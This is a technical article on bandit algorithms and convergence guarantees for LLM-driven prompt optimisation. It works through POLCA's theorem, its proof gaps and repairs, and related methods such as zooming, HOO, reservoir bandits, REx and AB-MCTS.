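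The simplest method is to lay a fixed mesh over the space and run UCB1 on the mesh points. POLCA's filter is similar, but its mesh forms gradually from the LLM optimiser's proposals. A fixed mesh is essentially optimal in the worst case on a line, which Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, found odd because the method uses the distances only once. The worst case involves contrived payoffs that make the best arm very hard to find. For more ordinary payoffs, they proposed the *zooming algorithm*, which makes the mesh finer where values look high.

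In the zooming algorithm, each active arm has a confidence radius, which works like the bonus in a UCB score. With L = 1, an arm covers every other arm within this radius, because the noise could still hide any difference in value between them. The algorithm repeats two steps:

- If some arm is not covered, make it active.
- Play the active arm with the highest sum of its average and twice its radius.

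Good arms get more plays, so their radii shrink faster and stop covering some of their neighbours, which then become active. Bad arms keep large radii, so few arms near them become active.

The regret after t plays grows no faster than about t^((z+1)/(z+2)), ignoring logarithms, where z is the *zooming dimension*. It measures how quickly the number of regions needed to cover the nearly optimal arms grows as the regions shrink. In a ten-dimensional cube where an arm's payoff falls in proportion to its distance from a single best point, z is 0 and the exponent is 1/2. A bound based on the whole cube has an exponent of 11/12. For t = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 100 and about 4,600. The later version, *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), shows that the algorithm needs only a weaker form of the Lipschitz condition.

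By this standard, a fixed ε of 0.1 is very small at the start of a search. With L = 1, σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the bonus shrinks to 0.1 only after 691 evaluations of one candidate. Until then, the scores can't reliably distinguish that candidate from a neighbour 0.1 away, so storing both mostly wastes evaluations on a difference too small to detect.

An LLM-driven search can't simply adopt the zooming algorithm, which needs to be able to select an uncovered arm whenever one exists, because an LLM can't produce a prompt at a given point in embedding space on request. A search could approximate the algorithm more closely by keeping rejected proposals and reconsidering them as ε shrinks around good candidates, but POLCA discards them.

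*Hierarchical optimistic optimisation* (HOO) refines regions instead of single arms. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, start with a tree that splits the space into two regions, each of those into two smaller ones, and so on. A region at depth h that has received T of the t evaluations so far gets the score

average of its evaluations + √(2 log t / T) + ν ρ^h.

The first two terms are UCB1 applied to the region. The third accounts for how much better the region's best point may be than its average, and it shrinks as the regions get smaller because ρ is less than 1. A region's final score is the smaller of this sum and the higher of its two halves' final scores. The method follows the higher-scoring half at each split until it reaches a region it has not tried, then evaluates a point there.

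If the payoff has finitely many peaks and the user knows how sharply it falls away from them, HOO's regret grows only as about √n, whatever the dimension of the space. The user supplies that knowledge through the parameters ν and ρ. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) notes that HOO and several successors assume the smoothness is known. Prompt optimisers don't know how smoothly the payoff varies across embeddings.

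When candidates are lists of numbers, an LLM can work with regions directly. Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-based Global Optimization with Search Space Partitioning*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, had LLMs tune settings such as the dimensions of car parts. Their method splits the space into boxes based on the points evaluated so far and scores each box:

box score = best value found + α × (β₁ × size + β₂ × uncertainty).

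All three quantities are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty term is a variant of UCB-V's bonus. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.01, so the search explores large and uncertain boxes first and concentrates on the best ones later. It samples boxes with probability proportional to their scores, then prompts the LLM with their boundaries to generate new points inside them.

In a test on vehicle safety, picking boxes uniformly at random gave the worst results. Replacing the UCB-V term with UCB1's bonus slowed the search and worsened its final result, because it kept exploring boxes with consistently mediocre values. These results support choosing regions by score, but Schwanke and colleagues give no regret guarantee. They also rate a box by its best single value, which favours boxes that got a lucky score. Their noise test used a standard deviation of 1% of the value range, while the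 standard deviation of pass/fail scores can reach 50%.

### What the filter and ε change in practice

Ren and colleagues tested the filter on the shop tasks, with six runs per version. They also tested a summariser, an LLM that reads the search history and writes general advice for the LLM optimiser. Each component clearly improved on a version of POLCA with neither. Ren and colleagues attribute the filter's benefit to the evaluations it saves. With five selected prompts, five proposals and two tasks each, a round takes 20 evaluations if the filter admits every proposal and 14 if it discards three.

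They then varied ε on the shop tasks and on the Lean translations, with three runs per setting:

| Setting | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| ε = 0 (no filtering) | Worst performance throughout |
| Moderate ε | Faster progress with almost no loss in the final result, and little sensitivity to the exact value |
| Large ε | Fastest progress at first, but a lower final result |

We would expect this from the zooming argument. Early on, noisy scores can't distinguish similar candidates, so a large ε loses little and saves evaluations. Later, the remaining improvements are smaller, and a large ε discards some of them. Starting with a large ε and reducing it might save early evaluations without losing these later improvements, but these experiments kept ε fixed within each run. They also ranked candidates by average score, not UCB score. The filter should matter more under the UCB rule, because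 each new candidate gets a bonus that leads to further evaluations.

The benefit probably does not come from novelty itself. Zhang and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by its distance to the nearest earlier one, much as the filter does. Across 15 LLMs, average novelty was almost unrelated to the final result. Novel proposals were more likely to set a new best score only when the search stayed concentrated in one region, and the most successful LLMs mostly made small improvements close to good candidates. A large ε blocks these small steps, which is another reason to set it just high enough to catch rewordings.

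## The convergence theorem and its proof

Ren and colleagues combine the UCB score, the strict-improvement assumption and the novelty filter in their main theorem, which bounds how many of a search's n selections can go to candidates that are not near-optimal.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem covers the simplified loop, with one new score and one proposal per selection. Under the assumptions about noise and improvement,

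expected number of selections of candidates worth at most B − γ ≲ (B/(2γδ0) + 64σ²N_ε/γ²) × log n.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term in the brackets comes from waiting for the LLM optimiser to find improvements. The second comes from the evaluations needed to tell better candidates from worse ones when scores are noisy.

In a summary for general readers, Ren and colleagues write that POLCA "converges to near-optimal solutions even when feedback is noisy". Convergence here refers to how the search divides its selections among candidates. Dividing the bound by n gives an upper limit on the expected share of selections that go to candidates worth at most B − γ. This share tends to zero if N_ε stays fixed, because log n grows far more slowly than n. The search may keep returning to weak candidates forever, though more and more rarely, and it need not settle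 on a single good one.

The theorem also bounds the probability that a search never selects a near-optimal candidate. Such a search spends all n selections on worse candidates, so this probability is at most the expected share of selections spent on them. If the bound on the expected number of these selections is 13% of n, a search has at least an 87% chance of selecting a near-optimal candidate at least once. The theorem does not identify that candidate, so the search needs a further rule for choosing which candidate to return.

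If we replace N_ε with the number of candidates the filter has admitted, the share still tends to zero as long as that number grows more slowly than n/log n.

### Dividing the values into bands

The proof must show that a better candidate is eventually chosen over a mediocre one. This requires a better candidate to exist, with a lead large enough for evaluations to detect. Ren and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to B into bands of width γ/2. With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, there are twenty bands, each 0.05 wide. Eighteen lie below 0.9, where near-optimal values begin.

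A strict improvement on any candidate in the band from 0.50 to 0.55 gains more than 0.10, so its value is above 0.60. It therefore beats every candidate in the band by more than 0.05, or γ/2 in general.

Bands of the full width γ would not guarantee such a lead. In a band from 0.50 to 0.60, an improvement on the worst candidate might have a value of 0.601 while the best candidate in the band has a value of 0.600. Telling those two apart would take millions of evaluations.

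### Waiting for a better candidate

Whenever the search selects a candidate from the band, the LLM optimiser makes a strict improvement with probability at least δ0. The probability that it fails 2 log n/δ0 times is at most

(1 − δ0)^(2 log n / δ0) ≤ exp(−2 log n) = 1/n².

With n = 1,000 and δ0 = 0.2, this quota is 69 selections, although the first improvement takes at most five selections on average. The selections can go to any candidates in the band and need not be consecutive.

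### Ruling out the rest of the band

Suppose the search has stored a candidate whose true value is above 0.60. With high probability, its UCB score never falls below that true value. The search can then select a candidate from the 0.50–0.55 band only if that candidate's UCB score is above 0.60.

This is the situation in the proof for a fixed list, with a gap of at least γ/2. The number of evaluations after which the search stops selecting the worse candidate is therefore

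16σ² log n / (γ/2)² = 64σ² log n / γ².

At that point the bonus is at most γ/4, or 0.025 in the example. With high probability, the average is also less than 0.025 above the true value. Even a candidate at the top of the band then has a UCB score below 0.55 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.60.

The argument breaks down if one of these events occurs:

| Event | Probability at most |
|---|---|
| The band uses up its quota without a strict improvement | 1/n² |
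| The better candidate's UCB score falls below its true value | 1/n |
| The worse candidate's average is still too high after its further evaluations | 1/n² |

Any of them could waste all n selections, so together they add at most n × (1/n + 2/n²) = 1 + 2/n ≤ 3 to the expected number. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the fixed-list theorem with the same constants, 16 and 3, in *Bandit Algorithms*.

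### Adding up the bands and the candidates

There are at most 2B/γ bands to count and at most N_ε candidates, so

expected number of selections ≤ (2B/γ) × (2 log n / δ0) + N_ε × (64σ² log n / γ² + 3).

The first part equals 4B log n/(γδ0), which is eight times the corresponding term in the printed theorem. The difference is not visible there because the theorem uses ≲, which ignores constant factors.

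Once the search finds a candidate worth 0.61, it stops selecting candidates in the 0.50–0.55 band. It can keep selecting candidates in the new candidate's own band until it finds one worth more than 0.70. The assumption guarantees such an improvement for every candidate below the near-optimal range, so only near-optimal candidates can keep a large share of the selections in a long search. The search may visit the bands in any order, and a band it skips uses no selections.

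Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms use a similar argument, called the fitness-level method. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) explains that they sort candidates into levels of quality and find a lower bound on the chance of leaving each level. The reciprocal of that bound is an upper bound on the expected time spent at the level, and adding these up gives an upper bound on the expected total time. The method works for algorithms that keep their best candidate, because they never return to a level they have left. With noisy scores, a search can go back to a lower band, which is why POLCA's bound needs its second term.

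The same reasoning removes the logarithm from the first term of the bound. Each selection in a band succeeds with probability at least δ0, so the expected number of selections up to the first success is at most 1/δ0. Using this expectation instead of the quota that makes success nearly certain reduces the first term to 2B/(γδ0), which does not depend on the horizon.

Even this may be too high, because the fitness-level bound assumes the worst case, in which an algorithm visits every level in turn (*Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, 2021). An LLM that raises a prompt's score from 0.40 to 0.70 in one rewrite skips several levels.

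### A worked example

Let B = 1, γ = 0.1, δ0 = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and N_ε = 50. The two terms in the printed theorem are

B/(2γδ0) = 1/(2 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 25

64σ²N_ε/γ² = 64 × 0.25 × 50/0.01 = 80,000.

If we read ≲ as "at most", the bound is 80,025 log n. For n = 1,000 this is about 553,000, which is uninformative because a search with 1,000 selections cannot waste more than 1,000. The bound falls below n only at about 1.1 million selections. It is 13% of n at ten million and 1.5% at a hundred million. Ren and colleagues' runs on the shop tasks made only 500 selections.

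Almost all of the bound consists of evaluations that rule out candidates. At 1.1 million selections, the proof allows each of the fifty candidates about 22,000 evaluations after a better one appears. Using the proof's constant of 200 in place of 25 changes the total by only 0.2%.

If scores have no noise, σ = 0 and the second term vanishes. The printed bound is then 25 log n, or 173 selections out of 1,000. The proof's constant is eight times larger, which gives a bound of 200 log n, or 1,382 selections. This exceeds the total of 1,000, so the bound is again uninformative.

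The earlier bound for building on the best candidate so far is better than either. With exact scores, the UCB rule always builds on the best candidate so far, so it takes at most 50 selections on average to produce a near-optimal one. After that, it never selects a worse candidate, so the expected number of wasted selections is at most 50 for any horizon.

Strictly, this limit applies to selections, not evaluations. The formula in the theorem adds up all the evaluations of each candidate, including the one on entry. Even with exact scores, newly admitted candidates can be poor, and each uses one evaluation. Together, these evaluations add at most N_ε to the count.

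### How the LLM optimiser enters the bound

The success probability δ0 appears only in the first term. Doubling it to 0.4 in the noisy example lowers that term from 25 to 12.5 and the whole bound by less than 0.02%. Even with the proof's larger constant, the first term would match the second only if δ0 fell to 0.0005, or one success in 2,000 proposals.

A better LLM optimiser can still help considerably. The bound becomes informative only in searches long enough to give the optimiser ample time to improve on every band. In a search with 500 selections, the success probability can determine whether a near-optimal candidate appears at all. Even with exact scores, lowering δ0 from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the upper limit on the average wait from 50 selections to 500.

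The step γ appears in both terms, and the noise term is proportional to 1/γ². Doubling γ to 0.2 cuts the noise term from 80,000 to 20,000, and the bound falls below n at about 249,000 selections. But the guarantee then covers only candidates worth at most 0.8, so the search could still select only candidates worth 0.81.

The three pairs of γ and δ0 considered earlier for a single optimiser show the trade-off. The last column applies to a search of ten million selections, with the same σ and N_ε as before.

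| γ | δ0 | First term | Noise term | Limit on the share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 33 | 320,000 | 52% to candidates worth 0.95 or less |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 25 | 80,000 | 13% to candidates worth 0.90 or less |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 50 | 20,000 | 3% to candidates worth 0.80 or less |

If all three pairs fit the optimiser, all three limits hold for the same search, and a longer search extends the guarantee to higher values.

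Which kind of optimiser the bound favours also depends on the noise. Zhang and colleagues found that strong LLM optimisers make frequent small improvements, while weaker ones have occasional breakthroughs and then stagnate. As a rough model, suppose one optimiser gains 0.05 in 30% of its proposals and another gains 0.2 in 2% of them. With exact scores, the first terms are 33 and 125, which favours frequent small gains. With noise, the totals are about 320,000 and 20,000, which favours rare large gains, because small ones take many more evaluations to confirm.

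The noisy comparison is not quite fair, because the first optimiser's guarantee extends to 0.95 and the second's only to 0.8. The study by Zhang and colleagues also provides little evidence on this comparison, because a computer can score solutions exactly in three of their four kinds of task.

The other two quantities affect only the noise term. Halving N_ε halves that term, and the bound falls below n at about 527,000 selections. Halving σ instead cuts the term to a quarter, and the crossing comes at about 249,000 selections. Averaging four tasks per selection to halve σ saves calls to the LLM optimiser but hardly any evaluations.

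### A guarantee without a noise term

Acharya and colleagues prove a convergence bound for their prompt optimiser in which noise does not appear. Suppose the best prompt needs K gains of a minimum size to come close to the optimum, and each step produces such a gain with probability at least p. Then

(2K + 8 ln(1/δ)) / p

steps are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. With nine gains to make, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 210 steps.

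The search scores each prompt once on a fixed validation set and keeps that score, so the guarantee has no noise term. It concerns the best score on that set, not the true value, so a prompt that was lucky on those questions can count as optimal.

Acharya and colleagues also calculated how many examples their search would need to re-score every prompt at each step. The search keeps four prompts and writes three new versions of each. It would need 145 fresh examples per prompt to limit to 5% the chance that the best true value drops by more than 0.2 in one step. This number also grows with the inverse square of the allowed drop, so a limit of 0.05 would take about 2,300. They therefore kept the first scores. POLCA pools its evaluations, so it needs to gather enough examples for a precise score only once per candidate, not at every step.

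### Gaps in the proof

The proof assumes that a strict improvement is available to the search as soon as the LLM optimiser proposes it. But the novelty filter may discard the improvement as too similar to a stored candidate, in which case it gets no UCB score and cannot outrank the rest of the band.

The smoothness condition closes this gap, because it guarantees a stored neighbour worth at most Lε less than the discarded candidate. Suppose Lε is at most γ/4. For the 0.50–0.55 band, the discarded improvement was worth more than 0.60, so its stored neighbour is worth more than 0.575. The lead over the band is now γ/4 instead of γ/2, and ruling out a candidate takes

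16σ² log n / (γ/4)² = 256σ² log n / γ²

evaluations. In the worked example, the noise term rises to 320,000 and the bound falls below n only at about 4.9 million selections.

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this repair works if L is at most 0.25. If L is 1, ε must shrink to 0.025, and the filter may then admit many more candidates. For embeddings that vary in only three dimensions, the packing limit on N_ε rises from 9,261 to 531,441.

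A newly proposed candidate has no scores yet, so its noise cannot have influenced the search. An older neighbour's scores, however, may have affected which candidates the search selected and what the LLM optimiser proposed from them. Because the proof uses a stored neighbour, it requires the UCB scores of all stored candidates to stay above their true values. The probability that at least one does not is at most N_ε/n instead of 1/n.

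Another gap in the proof is that Ren and colleagues condition on a candidate's total number of evaluations and then apply the tail bound as if that number had been fixed in advance. The proof uses a worse candidate's average after its further 64σ² log n/γ² evaluations, but how many it had before those depends on its scores, because a lucky candidate is selected more often.

An exercise by Lattimore and Szepesvári shows how badly this can go wrong in general. Suppose scores are normally distributed and someone keeps evaluating a candidate until its average exceeds the limit in the tail bound. With no cap on the number of evaluations, this eventually happens with probability 1, even though the tail bound assigns it a small probability.

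Adding up the failure probabilities over all n possible counts, as in the fixed-list proof, solves this problem. The third probability in the table of failures rises from 1/n² to 1/n, so the total addition is 2 + 1/n, which is still at most 3.

The proof also conditions on which candidates the search has stored by the end, and this too gives information about the scores. For example, a search may have stored a particular child only because its parent scored well early on and was selected more often. Given that the child is stored, the parent's early scores are likely to be higher than its true value.

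### A repaired and tighter bound

All of these conditioning problems disappear if the proof uses a single event for the whole search. *bandit theory part i* (2016) presents the fixed-list proof using one high-probability event that covers every arm at every time. For POLCA, the event is that every stored candidate's average stays within one bonus of its true value at every number of evaluations up to n.

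For each candidate and each count, the average is too high with probability at most 1/n², and the same bound holds for it being too low. Over N_ε candidates and n counts, the event fails with probability at most 2N_ε/n. A failure wastes at most n selections, so this adds at most 2N_ε to the expected number of wasted selections.

Lattimore and Szepesvári note that the tail bound holds if each new score is centred and sub-Gaussian given everything that has happened so far, so the candidates need not be independent of earlier scores. A new run on a freshly drawn task meets this condition even if the prompt came out of a long chain of noisy decisions. A new candidate's first score may not meet it, because that score comes from its parent's tasks.

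If the event holds, the rest is arithmetic. Let the bands have any width w. A strict improvement, or its stored neighbour, then leads every candidate in the band by more than

g = γ − w − Lε.

A candidate's UCB score is at most two bonuses above its true value, and two bonuses add up to no more than g after 16σ² log n/g² evaluations. Using the expected wait of 1/δ0 for each band, and provided that w is at most γ and g is positive,

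expected number of selections ≤ B/(wδ0) + N_ε × (16σ² log n / g² + 3).

The width w appears only in the proof, so it can take whatever value gives the best bound. Narrower bands mean more waits for improvements but a larger lead, and in the worked example the waits add very little to the bound. The table compares bands of width γ/2 with bands a tenth as wide, each with and without an allowance for discarded improvements.

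| Band width w | Lε | Lead g | Noise term, to multiply by log n | Bound falls below n at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ/2 | 0 | 0.5γ | 80,000 | 1.1 million |
| γ/2 | γ/4 | 0.25γ | 320,000 | 4.9 million |
| γ/20 | γ/4 | 0.7γ | 40,800 | 540,000 |
| γ/20 | 0 | 0.95γ | 22,200 | 279,000 |

With narrow bands, the repaired bound is about half the original one, even though it covers the case where the filter discards improvements. The extra waits add only about 900 selections.

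A machine-checked proof would confirm these repairs. Faber (2026), in *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised the UCB rule and its regret bounds in a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. The formalisation assumes a fixed, finite set of arms that includes the best one. A proof for POLCA would also have to cover a list that starts with one candidate and grows depending on the scores.

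Better constants can reduce the noise term by only a limited amount. For a fixed list with normally distributed noise, Lai and Robbins' lower limit is about 2σ² log n/γ² selections for each candidate that is γ worse than the best. Under any generally good rule, fifty such candidates take at least about 2,500 log n selections in long runs. Some UCB rules reach this limit, but Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that terms the limit ignores can dominate at realistic horizons. If the same limit applies to a growing list, a better rule and a sharper proof could lower the last noise term in the table by a factor of about nine at most. Any further reduction would require less noise, fewer stored candidates or a larger γ.

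## Other models of where candidates come from

The theorem in *POLCA* describes the LLM optimiser by the step γ and the success probability δ0. Other guarantees for the same kind of search describe the optimiser differently, and each leaves out something the others include.

### Independent draws from a reservoir

If a search sends the LLM the same instructions every time and never shows it an earlier result, each proposal is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which bandit theorists call a reservoir. Berry and colleagues formalised this problem in 1997 as a bandit with infinitely many arms. At each step, the gambler either replays an arm he has already drawn or draws a new one.

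What matters is how often the reservoir yields an arm close to the best it can produce. If the highest possible value is μ*, the usual assumption is that for small ε and up to a constant factor,

probability that a draw is worth more than μ* − ε ≈ ε^β.

If values are spread evenly up to μ*, the exponent β is 1. The larger it is, the rarer good arms are.

The gambler must now divide his pulls between drawing more arms and testing the ones he has. In 2008 Wang, Audibert and Munos gave a rule that draws a new arm whenever the number of arms is below a threshold that grows with the time t, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest UCB-V score. The threshold is t^(β/(β+1)) if β is at least 1 or μ* is the highest possible reward, and t^(β/2) otherwise. Carpentier and Valko (2015) studied the quality of the final pick instead. Their algorithm draws all its arms at the start, tests each once,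 continues with a UCB rule and returns the arm it has pulled most.

*Bandits on graphs and structures* compares the resulting rates. Over n pulls, regret grows as √n for β up to 1 and as n^(β/(β+1)) above that. The shortfall of the final pick shrinks as 1/√n for β up to 2 and as n^(−1/β) above that. In general, no rule can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. The table shows these rates for 10,000 pulls, ignoring constants and logarithms.

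| β | Chance that a draw is within 0.1 of the top | Arms drawn under the 2008 rule | Average loss per pull | Shortfall of the final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1% | 464 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1,585 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

For β = 2, the final pick can be good even though the average pull is not, because a search judged only on its final pick can draw and test more arms. Both rules need β, but Carpentier and Valko also showed that a search can estimate β accurately enough from the draws.

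These rates measure the loss against the very best value, while the theorem in *POLCA* only counts candidates that fall short by a fixed amount. A reservoir has a similar guarantee. Let P be the chance that a draw comes within γ of the top, and draw about log n / P candidates at the start. The probability that all of them miss is at most 1/n. If at least one succeeds, every candidate more than 2γ below the top trails the best one by more than γ, and the bound for a fixed list applies. So

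expected selections of candidates more than 2γ below the top ≤ (log n / P) × (16σ² log n / γ² + 3) + 1.

With P = 2%, γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this is 52% of ten million selections and 7% of a hundred million. P replaces both δ0 and N_ε, since it determines how long the search waits for a good candidate and how many others it must test meanwhile.

This model's weakness is that P can be extremely small when proposals don't build on earlier candidates. Suppose a prompt needs ten improvements, each raising its score by 0.1, and the LLM makes each one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An LLM writing from scratch has to make all ten in the same prompt, which happens about once in 9.8 million draws. A search with exact scores that builds on its best candidate needs at most 50 proposals on average. In the shop example, the final prompt contained more than a dozen rules, and an LLM that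 never saw a failed conversation would have had to guess them all.

However, a search that always starts afresh cannot get stuck on a candidate that the LLM cannot improve. P may also be large enough for short programs. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repairing programs by simple rules did only slightly better than sampling the same number of new programs from the original prompt.

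### How closely the proposals cover the optimum

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, also treat the LLM as a reservoir, but one that changes during the search because the LLM reads the results so far. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts each candidate's value and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The UCB score is the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty, so a candidate has a score before its first evaluation. The search draws the next candidate to evaluate with probability proportional to

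(LLM's probability of proposing it) × exp(η × UCB score).

In practice, the LLM writes a pool of candidates, and the search samples from the pool with weights exp(η × UCB score). A larger η favours high scores more strongly.

The analysis splits the loss of each evaluation into two parts. The *discovery gap* is the difference between the best possible value and the best value among the candidates that the LLM could currently propose. The rest is the difference between that reachable value and the value of the candidate the search chose. With high probability, over n evaluations,

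average loss ≤ average of L r^χ + 2√(C w I / n) + average of [ζ + (1/η) log(1/(ρκ))].

The terms have the following meanings:

- The distance from the optimum to the nearest candidate that the LLM could propose in a given round is r. The constants L and χ limit how quickly values fall with distance from the optimum.
- The middle term is the usual regret of a Gaussian-process search. I measures how much n evaluations can teach the model, w is the square of the multiple in the UCB score, and C depends on the assumed noise.
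- The probability that the LLM proposes a candidate whose UCB score is within ζ of the highest available is κ. The tolerance ζ is free to choose, and ρ is the failure chance allowed in that round.

The last term has a short proof. Let a be the highest available UCB score. Candidates within ζ of a have a total weight of at least κ exp(η(a − ζ)). Candidates more than ζ + s below a have a total weight of less than exp(η(a − ζ − s)). The probability of drawing one of these lower-scoring candidates is therefore at most exp(−ηs)/κ, which equals ρ when s = (1/η) log(1/(ρκ)).

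| Quantity | What it describes | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Chance that a proposal gains more than γ on its parent | Waiting term grows as 1/δ0 |
| γ | Size of that gain | Sets how close to the ceiling the guarantee reaches; noise term grows as 1/γ² |
| r | Distance from the optimum to the nearest possible proposal | Adds L r^χ to the average loss |
| κ | Probability of proposing a candidate with a high UCB score | Adds log(1/κ)/η to the average loss |

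δ0 and κ are both probabilities that a proposal is useful, but δ0 depends on true values, which are never observed. κ depends on UCB scores, which the search can calculate, so it could estimate κ during the run. The guarantee is also much less sensitive to κ than to δ0. With η = 100, reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bound by only 0.046, while the same reduction in δ0 multiplies the waiting term by 100.

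A small κ has this little effect on the bound because the bound covers evaluations but not LLM calls. If κ is 0.001, the LLM must write about a thousand candidates to get one with a high score, and a pool of a hundred contains such a candidate less than 10% of the time. The theorem assumes an exact draw from the weighted distribution, which a small pool only approximates. Making many LLM calls to reduce the number of evaluations is reasonable when each evaluation is a laboratory experiment, but less so when an evaluation costs about as much as a proposal.

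The theorem also does not require r to shrink. If the LLM's proposals never come near the optimum, the bound stays at L r^χ however long the search runs. The strict-improvement assumption could fill this gap. Suppose scores are exact, the LLM always revises the best candidate so far, and the search evaluates each proposal as it comes. With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ0 = 0.2, a candidate worth more than 0.1 is within reach at the start, so the discovery gap is below 0.9. After one success it is below 0.8, and so on. Each success takes five rounds on average, so until the best candidate is near-optimal the gaps add up to at most

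5 × (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 22.5.

After that, the gap is at most 0.1 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, the average discovery gap is therefore at most about 0.12.

Yu and colleagues count every candidate with a probability above zero as one the LLM could propose. An LLM that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every text up to its length limit some probability, so r is zero from the start, and only κ reflects how unlikely the LLM is to propose the prompts with the highest UCB scores. If those prompts have a combined probability of 10^−100, log(1/κ) is about 230, and η would have to exceed 2,300 to bring this part of the bound down to 0.1.

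The middle term requires a statistical model whose error estimates hold across the whole space of candidates. Yu and colleagues let the LLM narrow the search to a set of numerical settings, such as those of a training program, and refit the model whenever the LLM changes that set, although the theorem assumes one model throughout. Assuming a model with reliable error estimates is harder to defend for free text, because in the shop experiment regression models trained on prompt embeddings did no better than average scores.

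### Convergence by never forgetting the best

*On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* assumes far less about the LLM. The prompt contains a short list of network settings with their scores, and the LLM writes a list of new ones. Only finitely many lists are possible because the numbers have finitely many digits, and each new list depends only on the current one. The search is therefore a finite Markov chain, a process that moves at random between a fixed number of states.

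If the prompt always contains the best settings so far, an optimal setting stays on the list once the LLM has found it. Suppose that whenever the list has no optimal setting, the next round produces one with probability at least p > 0. Then the probability that the search has not found one after t rounds is at most (1 − p)^t. This bound tends to zero, which gives the almost-sure convergence that the paper proves.

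The guarantee depends very little on the LLM. In one test, a setting consisted of three whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there were a billion possibilities. A program that guessed at random and remembered its best guess would also converge with probability 1, after up to a billion guesses on average. For a long prompt, p may be so small that the guarantee has no practical meaning. Sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens can make p zero, and then the proof no longer applies.

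The LLM's ability affects only the speed of convergence. For a suitably chosen distribution of starting lists, the expected distance from the optimal score is multiplied by q each round, where q is the highest probability, over all lists without an optimal setting, that a round brings no improvement. So 1 − q plays a similar role to δ0, except that it counts improvements of any size.

If L copies of the same LLM work in parallel on a shared list, the probability that they all fail is λ^L, where λ is the probability that one copy fails. The paper tested this with Falcon3-7B, a small open model, on a problem of dividing transmission power. A single copy closed about 1.3% of the remaining gap per round. For five copies, the formula predicts 6.4%, and the measured figure was 6.0%. Five copies make five times as many proposals, so running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number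 of evaluations.

The proof assumes that each setting has a fixed score, with no noise. With noisy scores, the rule for keeping the best settings would favor those that scored well by luck. Suppose the list holds five prompts, and the search tests each new prompt once on ten tasks. Among about 90 prompts with a true pass rate of 50%, five will on average pass at least eight tasks and fill the list. A prompt with a true pass rate of 70% may then have to pass at least nine to displace one of them, and it has a 15% chance of doing so. Finding an optimal prompt would no longer be enough, because luckier prompts could displace it.

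### Rating a candidate by its offspring

The UCB score rates a candidate by its own value, but selecting a candidate also prompts the LLM to write a new version of it. Under the strict-improvement assumption, every candidate below the near-optimal range has the same minimum chance of producing a good child, so its own value is enough to guide selection. If that chance varies, a mediocre candidate can be a better parent than the leader.

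Suppose a short outline prompt scores 0.50 and four rewrites of it score 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The LLM has rewritten the leader, which scored 0.80, ten times, with scores between 0.60 and 0.78. Assume that scores are exact and that one parent's rewrites are independent draws from the same distribution, without ties. A fifth rewrite of the outline then has a 1/5 chance of beating the other four and setting a new record, because each of the five is equally likely to be the best. An eleventh rewrite of the leader has a 1/11 chance of beating the other ten, and it must also exceed 0.80 to set a record. The outline is therefore the better prompt to rewrite next if the goal is a new record, although it has the lowest score.

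Tang and colleagues' method, REx, estimates the chance that the next repair of a program solves the problem completely. A program that passes a share h of its tests and has had N unsuccessful repairs gets the distribution

Beta(1 + C h, 1 + C (1 − h) + N),

where C sets how much weight the test results carry. The search then chooses the program to repair by Thompson sampling. The mean of the distribution is

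(1 + C h) / (2 + C + N).

(The paper prints 2C in the denominator, but the distribution gives C.)

With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with a mean of 0.75, and one that passes 60% starts with 0.58. After four failed repairs, the first program's mean drops to 0.56, so the search becomes more likely to choose the second. The starting means are very optimistic as literal probabilities, since few programs that fail a fifth of their tests have a 75% chance of being fixed at the next attempt, but the search only uses them to rank programs.

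REx also treats the empty program as an arm, and repairing it means writing a new program from scratch. The search can therefore return to the original reservoir whenever its existing programs have failed often enough. However, REx does not credit a parent for a child that is better but still imperfect. It would count each of the outline's four rewrites as a failure, even though one became the leader.

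Misaki, Inoue and colleagues do give such credit in their tree search, AB-MCTS, which they describe in *Wider or Deeper?* (2025). The tree links each candidate to its children. Starting at the root, the search chooses at every node between creating another child and moving down to an existing one. It draws a predicted score for each option and follows the highest. In one version, a mixed statistical model describes the scores in the branch below child j:

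score = α_j + noise, with α_j drawn from Normal(m, s²).

The search estimates m and s from all the branches at that node. A new child has no scores of its own, so its prediction uses a fresh draw of α. At the outline, the leader's branch has eleven scores, which leave little doubt about its typical level. The prediction for a fifth rewrite is much less certain, because only four branches show how widely α varies. So its draw will sometimes be the highest, and the search will then rewrite the outline again.

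Several recent searches use a rule called PUCT, which comes from game-playing programs:

PUCT score = Q + c s P × √(1 + t) / (1 + v).

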